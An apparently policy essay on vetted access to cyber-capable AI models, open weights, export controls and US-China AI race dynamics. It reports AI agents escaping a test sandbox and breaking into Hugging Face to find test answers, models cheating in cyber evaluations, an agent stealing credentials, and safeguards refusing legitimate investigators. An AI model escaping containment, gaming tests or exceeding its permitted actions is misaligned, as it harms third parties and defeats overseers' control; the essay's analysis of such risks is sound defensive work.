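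Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos models themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
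| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but now slower | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

Anthropic requires individuals to have a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and attest that they use a second proof of identity at login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, they must also attest to background checks and show evidence of their testing work, such as accreditation. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse. Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works, and the criminals who stole one company's key to an AI service used it for about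 three weeks. But Anthropic relies partly on organisations' own word that their controls are in place.

OpenAI admitted individuals much earlier. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, when Glasswing had about 50 members, OpenAI began expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

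The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider set of security products. Daybreak also includes a project with the security company Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work. Red adds specialised cyber models and permits test attacks, but only organisations can apply for it.

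OpenAI says an individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. The company also considers how much the applicant could strengthen broader cybersecurity, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals with Blue generally get OpenAI's strongest general models, such as GPT-6 Astra, only with the standard safeguards. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos, so an independent researcher can now get closer to Anthropic's best cyber model than to OpenAI's.

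Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only for the two weeks before it published the weights, when selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

### Who was left out

Europe's banks were the first to complain. It-daily's *Banks worried* reports that in April Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, wanted the European Commission and European governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration for access to Mythos. The European Central Bank later told the heads of euro zone banks to prioritize protecting internet-connected systems. Euronext notes that those banks did not have access to Mythos at the time, so their supervisor was asking them to prepare for a model they could not test against their own systems.

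The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reports that talks between Brussels and Anthropic stalled and that the French bank BNP Paribas began working with Mistral on a European alternative. Mistral received one of the three failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Restricting access was meant to keep the capability among careful developers, but Mythos's absence from Europe gave a large bank a reason to help Mistral catch up.

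StateScoop reports that Anthropic gave American state and local governments credits for its publicly available models, along with training and help from its engineers. This is less than Glasswing provides, but the training may help a small town more than a stronger model would.

Organisations that hire a security firm face another difficulty, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI automatically lets an approved firm use its access for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service, and the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI directs such firms to a partner programme. These rules prevent approved firms from reselling access to people nobody has checked, but they slow down help for clients that cannot run the model themselves.

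### Each new user is a defender and a risk

If each user independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model or having their access stolen, the chance of at least one such case is 5% with 50 users, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. With 200,000 users, a developer should expect about 200 cases.

A stolen account does less lasting damage than a published model, because the developer can close it. Whether to admit an applicant therefore depends on how long misuse would continue. Let b be the damage that the applicant's defensive work prevents each month, H the number of months of access, e the chance that the access ends up with an attacker, and h the damage such an attacker would do each month. If the developer would notice the misuse after d months, and attackers will have an unguarded equivalent in T months, admitting the applicant does more good than harm when

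b × H > e × h × min(d, T).

The smaller of d and T matters because an attacker gains nothing from a stolen account once an equally good model is freely available without safeguards. Suppose an applicant's work would prevent $10,000 of damage a month for a year, or $120,000 in total. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker gets the account and does $20 million of damage a month, and that nobody would notice. The expected harm is then $20,000 for each month until an unguarded equivalent is available. If that takes a year, the expected harm is $240,000 and the developer should refuse the applicant. If it takes four months, the expected harm is $80,000 and the developer should accept.

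The sooner an unguarded equivalent appears, the less a developer achieves by withholding its own model. However, the example assumes that the applicant keeps benefiting from the developer's model after that. If the free equivalent would serve the applicant just as well, the benefit of early access also lasts only four months and is worth $40,000, so refusing is still right. A short head start favours wider access only if the restricted model remains more useful to defenders than the free equivalent, or if fixing flaws early prevents later attacks.

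Monitoring can matter more than either. If the developer notices misuse within three weeks, the expected harm in the example is about $14,000 whether the equivalent is four or twelve months away. That supports keeping users' data, even though it reduces their privacy. It also suggests that a developer who can't detect misuse quickly should admit fewer people.

Slow admission also does more harm when the head start is short. The first Glasswing partners had 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had 87. Since even a quick repair takes about two months to reach users, the June group had time for only one round of repairs. Individuals could not apply for Mythos until 39 days after the weights came out, so for them early access means access before the next open-weight model.

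Honest users who pass vetting can still lose control of a model. The security company Xbow tests clients' systems with AI agents. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that Xbow forgot to switch on its safety guardrails in one laboratory test, and an agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's other accounts. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat, by doing things the task did not allow, in 12.6% of its cyber test runs, and Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%. An approved penetration tester who gives such a model access to a client's network needs to be able to stop it.

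Developers can also give defenders a model's results without letting them direct the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic adopted this approach in August. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the list would still be useful to someone who stole it or who submitted another organisation's code.

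Direct access should therefore go first to organisations of any size that maintain widely used software and have engineers free to fix it. A hospital with two technicians would gain more from a product that uses the model in the background, and Anthropic is working with security vendors on such products.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Restrictions also hinder people who don't intend to attack anything. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic had expected this when it released Fable 5 in June. The model passed high-risk cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Dianne Penn, one of the company's heads of product, said in an interview that the caution would affect some legitimate security work (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

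The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents working without human direction entered through the system that processes datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. They left more than 17,000 recorded events, and Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

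The investigators wanted a model to read the attack log, reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models through commercial services. The log was full of attack commands and exploit code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

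Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a set of exploit-building tasks called ExploitGym. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found a zero-day in the software that supplied code packages and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out the usual classifiers to measure their full ability, so the attacking models faced fewer restrictions than the people investigating them.

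OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. This suggests that the lack of an arrangement for legitimate investigators was more of a problem than the safeguards themselves. But even the two-day target for Anthropic's quickest tier would be too slow for a company that applied during a weekend break-in. Defenders have to get approval before they need it or, as Hugging Face advises, keep their own model ready.

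Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese ones would do. But Delangue's business depends on open models. His company's disclosure is more cautious, and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It also does not name the services that refused, so outsiders cannot check whether another American model would have helped.

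Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the American tools that had failed it. There are also American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but they might not have worked as well.

### Nineteen days in June

A month before that attack, the US government had shown how quickly defenders can lose access to a closed model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply.

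The order followed a warning from Amazon that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Anthropic replied that the reported method worked only in narrow circumstances and had found a few minor flaws that were already public. It said other available models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. A group of prominent security experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem. But a senior government official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

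Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* puts the number at more than 100 American institutions. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July.

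In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported method. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them very strong. It also says that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the dispute still disrupts some of defenders' legitimate work.

A ban based on nationality was a poor response to a flaw in the safeguards, since Americans could exploit the flaw too. It also hurt foreign defenders longest. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners who had moved to Mythos 5 may have been able to go back to the older model. Still, a foreign bank or hospital now knows that it can lose an American model overnight through no fault of its own, while nobody can switch off an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

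### Who chooses, and who waits

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which security companies can use the best models. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security vendor with Mythos can offer customers something rivals without it cannot, so Anthropic's choices affect competition as well as safety. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

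As long as access is limited, somebody has to decide who gets it, and governments have not obviously done this better. The June order gave no details of the national security concern, and Anthropic says the only evidence it received was verbal. In the same month, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners that the administration had approved one by one. The Next Web (2026) described the two cases as a pattern in which leading models reach the market through access lists managed by the government. A government can at least claim to represent the public, but only its own public, and it may want to keep some flaws secret for its spies to use. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over work like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. Anthropic has had published application rules since October,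 which are a smaller step in the same direction.

Small maintainers also complain that large firms got a six-month start on them. Everybody uses Chrome and Linux and so benefits when large firms repair them, which is the usual reply to this complaint. The reply applies less to a bank's private systems, and it doesn't cover widely used software that one or two volunteers maintain. Anthropic did invite open-source maintainers to apply for access in April, and the foundations it worked with scanned some projects on their behalf. OpenAI was already checking individuals' identities automatically in February, which suggests that Anthropic could have gone further. OpenAI's cyber models were probably less dangerous than Mythos Preview, though, so giving access to the wrong person would have done less harm. Many maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and a stronger model would not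 have given them more time.

Some people also suspect that restricting access is a form of advertising. In April, Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" on his blog, Schneier on Security. He thought that OpenAI then described its own model as equally frightening partly to win back attention. In the same post, however, he wrote that people who were alarmed were right about the problem and only the timing was uncertain. Selective access also makes commercial sense because, as Axios observes, it lets both companies sell their most powerful models while they consider listing on the stock market. Outsiders have tested the model's abilities, so the commercial interest is less of a concern for claims about those abilities than for decisions about whom to admit. Anthropic or OpenAI may find a large customer more attractive than an equally deserving volunteer.

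### Cheap open models and the case against wide access

Delangue argues that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers already have. Even if only one in a hundred of GLM-5.3's monthly downloads went to a separate defender, about 4,000 people would have the model without needing a company's approval, compared with Glasswing's roughly 200 members. Defenders can use an open model during an emergency, keep their data private and adapt the model to their own systems.

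Criminals can download the same models, a point critics make against Hugging Face itself. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that one company counted 22 million downloads in 30 days and used the figure to argue that Hugging Face is a major distributor of models with no safety layer. Free weights also help most when the defender has servers and skilled staff, as Hugging Face did. A small clinic has neither and would probably be better protected by a vendor with access to a closed model.

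Wide access to closed models can also hasten misuse, because more users means more stolen access keys, more people looking for ways around the safeguards, and more answers for trailing developers to train on. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general method of bypassing any safeguard now in use. However, Fable and Mythos do not appear in the cyber cases in its September threat report, which is weak evidence that expanding access carefully is safe.

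Wide access is most dangerous when a model has no free equivalent, such as GPT-6 Astra in September. Restricting such a model for a few months can keep attackers from flaws they could not otherwise find. Once a comparable model is available to download, attackers who can run it are no longer stopped by the closed model's refusals, which still block investigators who have not prepared an alternative. Developers could reduce this problem for investigators by reviewing the safeguards on their older models each time a new open-weight model catches up with one of them.

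## Does the worry justify racing, restricting rivals, or cooperating with them?

People who expect other developers to catch up favor opposing policies. Anthropic says the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would then win the race. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants a pause followed by a deal with China. Each policy would change how long defenders have to repair a flaw before attackers can find it.

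### Keeping the lead

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that are ahead can shape its rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about hacking in November 2026. He said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American labs to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

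A lead helps against such attacks only if defenders use the better model to find flaws first and then install the fixes. A criminal with GLM-5.3 can break into an unpatched hospital whether the best American model is four months or four years ahead.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance. For software repair, a rough answer is that a two-month lead in finding and exploiting flaws allows one quick round of repairs, and a lead of more than four months also covers the full 90-day disclosure period. A longer lead would add little while maintainers have patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The case for a decisive lead therefore has to rest on something other than patching, such as military power.

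Companies also justify being at the frontier by saying that if they don't build the technology, someone worse will. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that when many actors can build powerful AI, the risk depends on how they build it, and that a careful company can push others to adopt its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

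The argument for racing is strongest if a developer with weaker safety commitments would build cyber-capable AI at the same time whether or not others raced. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

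Suppose a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability m months earlier than it otherwise would, and this causes its followers to reach it φm months earlier, where φ is between 0 and 1. Defenders' head start grows by m(1 − φ) months. If the leader gains six months and φ is 0, defenders gain six months too. If φ is 1, defenders gain nothing, and attackers get the capability six months sooner, when developers have repaired less of the world's software.

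ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American leaders, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It calls following in this way "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Drafting includes distillation, theft, using published research, adopting efficient methods the leaders have already proved, and buying the same practice environments for less.

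On these figures, Chinese developers gain about seven months from having somebody to follow. The estimate concerns general capability and doesn't give a value for φ, but it suggests that φ is well above zero. The "someone worse" argument is therefore a better reason for a careful company to keep up with its rivals than to extend a lead it already has.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects developers' caution. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

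A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, winning depends mostly on skill, and when μ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

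Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and now has a higher chance of disaster when it does. The two balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less caution.

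Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which every team knows all teams' capabilities. The table gives the results of their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
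| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. Adding teams usually raises it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. This gives some support to keeping a lead, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. It also fits Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising a pause unless it has a significant lead. But halving the enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead. A policy that increased both the lead and the enmity by 50% would make the leader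 no more careful than before.

CAISI and AISI publish estimates of the lag, from which companies can learn how close their rivals are. In the model, a race is more dangerous when companies know this than when they are completely ignorant. But defenders need the estimates to plan their repairs, so reducing enmity is more practical than keeping everyone ignorant.

The model fits a race to superintelligence better than it fits cybersecurity. In the model, one team wins, and only that team can cause a disaster. But OpenAI had an AI system comparable to Mythos Preview within weeks, and a developer in fifth place can still arm criminals by publishing its weights. The model also treats the teams' capabilities as independent, so it leaves out how followers benefit from the leader's work. It therefore helps explain why leaders become careless, but is little help in estimating how long defenders have.

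### Chips and distillation

The US government already tries to slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to chips. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called its second-tier chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by renting computing power in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

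Anthropic had asked for action of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the company blames smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation for keeping Chinese labs close to the leaders. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, closing the gaps in export controls would matter a great deal, because Chinese chips could not make up the difference soon.

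Chip limits also give Chinese developers a reason to use their chips more efficiently. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that the companies have turned to better algorithms and engineering to make up for their lack of computing power. In the earlier formula for the lag, t = ln(r)/ln(g), the controls raise r, the leader's advantage in computing, but may also raise g, the factor by which the computing needed falls each year. If controls double r from 5 to 10, the lag grows from 11 months to 15 if g stays at 6, but only to 13 if the shortage pushes g up to 8. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so small developers in other countries would benefit from the higher g without facing the controls.

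The controls also can't recall a model that is already public. They may delay GLM-5.3's successor, but people can already run GLM-5.3 on a rented server. The controls don't apply to a French developer such as Mistral either.

Measures against distillation are narrower than chip controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to combine them with chip limits and better protection against model theft. Measures against distillation target copying and leave Chinese companies free to do their own research, so they may cause less enmity than chip controls. Checks for fake accounts, which help stop distillation, can also catch criminals. But if distillation is only one part of drafting, stopping it completely would add less than seven months to the lag.

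### Should governments restrict open weights?

American policy has favoured open-weight models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to encourage them, partly so that American open models would become the global standard. Sherman wrote a year later that the United States had few restrictions on using Chinese models domestically. China's government also promotes open models, and in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 the State Council called for support for open-source projects. China requires companies to register public AI services, but that gives it no control over copies that people run on their own servers abroad.

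The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It exempts open-source developers from some duties, but not if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But as training becomes more efficient, models with the same capability can fall below the threshold. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train this year could be matched next year with about a sixth of that. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it would first have to identify them.

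None of these policies stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. Anthropic has asked governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, Kumari reports. Amodei says that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but he would test every powerful model, open or closed, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed its free competitors, but it would gain less if those rules also covered Claude.

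#### What a ban would cost

Open weights let an organisation keep its data private, adapt the model and rely on a copy that nobody can withdraw. AISI adds that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, needs access to the weights.

A national ban on Chinese open models would take these benefits from hospitals, American security firms and others who obey the law, but ransomware gangs would keep using their copies. Sherman accepts that such models could contain back doors and undercut American companies. He objects to judging a model by its country of origin instead of by what defenders can do with it, and calls for tests designed by people who do security work. Restricting a particular Chinese model in the most sensitive networks could still make sense if tests found a back door.

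A government could take the less drastic step of requiring hosting platforms to remove copies of models that users have altered to weaken their refusals. This would make misuse harder for people with little skill, who currently download these copies ready-made. A competent group could still make its own for a few thousand dollars, or find one on a platform in another country.

#### Reducing the risk before release

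Governments have more influence before a developer publishes a model's weights than afterwards. AISI says methods of training, safeguarding, auditing and controlling access could meaningfully reduce the risk from open models, especially in combination, although none guarantees safety.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, some of them at AISI, did this with material related to biological weapons. The model resisted later attempts to teach it that knowledge much better than models with conventional safeguards did, and its general abilities did not suffer. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

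Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is unlikely to work as well for hacking as for biology. A developer can remove articles about dangerous biological viruses without making the model worse at most other things, but it can't remove the knowledge of how software works from a model it sells to programmers. Leaving out published exploits and practice environments that reward attacks might slow a model's progress at building exploits, but the model would keep the general coding skill that Anthropic says led to Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

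A longer delay before publication is more promising. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but even a quick repair takes about two months to reach users. A two-month delay would have given defenders time to find some of the flaws the model could exploit, fix them and install the patches. Ordinary users would have had to wait those two months for the weights, though they could have used Z.ai's service in the meantime. But the US and Britain can't impose such a delay on a company in Beijing, even when their institutes publish test results before the weights come out, as they did for Kimi K3.

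### Would a pause let others overtake?

Critics of a slowdown think it would give China the lead. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praises Trump for saying that whoever wins AI wins. Whether the critics are right depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how fast the followers move during it.

Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader pauses for P months. During the pause, the follower progresses at a fraction v of its normal speed. The leader's remaining lead is then 6 − vP months.

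| Follower's speed during the pause | After a 3-month pause | After a 9-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed (v = 1) | Leader 3 months ahead | Follower 3 months ahead |
| Half speed (v = 0.5) | Leader 4.5 months ahead | Leader 1.5 months ahead |
| No progress (v = 0) | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader 6 months ahead |

At full speed, the critics are right about the nine-month pause but not about the three-month one. The shorter pause would leave defenders three months, enough for a quick round of repairs with the leader's next model unless maintainers needed the full 90 days.

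The pause has a different effect on flaws that the leader's current model can already find. If the follower keeps moving at full speed, defenders have six months to fix those flaws, the same as without a pause. If the follower slows to half speed during a nine-month pause, defenders have 10.5 months. Those with thousands of unpatched flaws might reasonably prefer that extra time to a longer head start with the next model.

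If the leader paused, a follower would probably keep advancing at nearly full speed at first, because it would still have six months of the leader's work to learn from. It would slow down as it ran out of things to copy. A short pause would therefore shorten the lead by almost the full length of the pause, and a long pause would shorten it by a smaller share of its length.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think. It compares limits on computing or on automated AI research with longer delays before release. Limits would shrink the lead, but less than one might expect, because capability grows with the logarithm of computing. With g = 6, an American company that gave up half its computing would lose about 4.6 months of lead. Release delays might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models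 to learn from.

Release delays also combine well with early defensive access, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview showed. However, holding back a finished model doesn't protect anyone from what it does while the company is using it internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is its AI computing, about nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months. AI systems increasingly do AI research, so a country with more computing will be able to run more AI researchers. He considers what would happen if China pooled its computing while American companies could not. If five American companies each had a fifth of the country's total, each would have only 1.8 times as much as China. The American advantage would also shrink if the chip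 controls failed.

#### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed that a group of agents could pursue targets nobody had given them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast. Patching known flaws would make such a botnet harder to build.

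He first asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. He then asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, he asked governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, which meant the United States would pursue coordination with China while keeping its own export controls. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

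Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is about half a year. If the leaders lost a year of progress by slowing down while followers kept moving at full speed, the leaders would end up about six months behind. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. His plan therefore depends on followers slowing down too, because of chip controls, a lack of new models to copy, or an agreement.

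Lifland (2026) replied on 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks an agreement that includes China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

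The disagreement is mainly about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If a few months are enough, the leaders can slow down alone. If it takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough, and chip controls can only provide more time for negotiations. The disagreement matters less to defenders repairing software, because even a few extra months would help them.

Trump rejected Amodei's plan in September, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese objection is understandable, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricted its access to chips and stayed ahead.

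### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments nevertheless started talking that month. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that AI agents found in the other's infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into websites without being told to, including an Australian government data portal. If they had broken into a Chinese power company's network, a quick and credible explanation would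 have mattered a great deal.

The September announcements left out the details that would make the channel useful. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an AI-assisted break-in, and who would answer at each end. A government that suspects espionage might not believe a message saying that the agents acted alone. The channel would work better if companies kept records of their agents' actions and could share them without revealing how the models were built.

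Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The military agreement is useful, but it does not address criminals who use downloaded models.

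The rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day of the meeting. The talks went ahead even though China had threatened countermeasures, so the two countries can apparently cooperate while restricting each other, at least for now. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

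Crime is probably the easiest subject for further cooperation. Xi said the two countries' work against drugs and online fraud had already produced results. Both have hospitals, banks and power grids that ransomware gangs could attack with the same open-weight model. They could warn each other about such attacks without discussing their own espionage, although China's restrictions on disclosing unpublished software flaws abroad would limit what its companies could share.

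Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A more modest agreement could still help defenders. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese regulators adopted such tests and delayed releasing the weights of models that did badly, defenders everywhere would gain time that American chip controls cannot guarantee. China would have its own reason to do this, because attackers can use a Chinese open-weight model against Chinese companies too.
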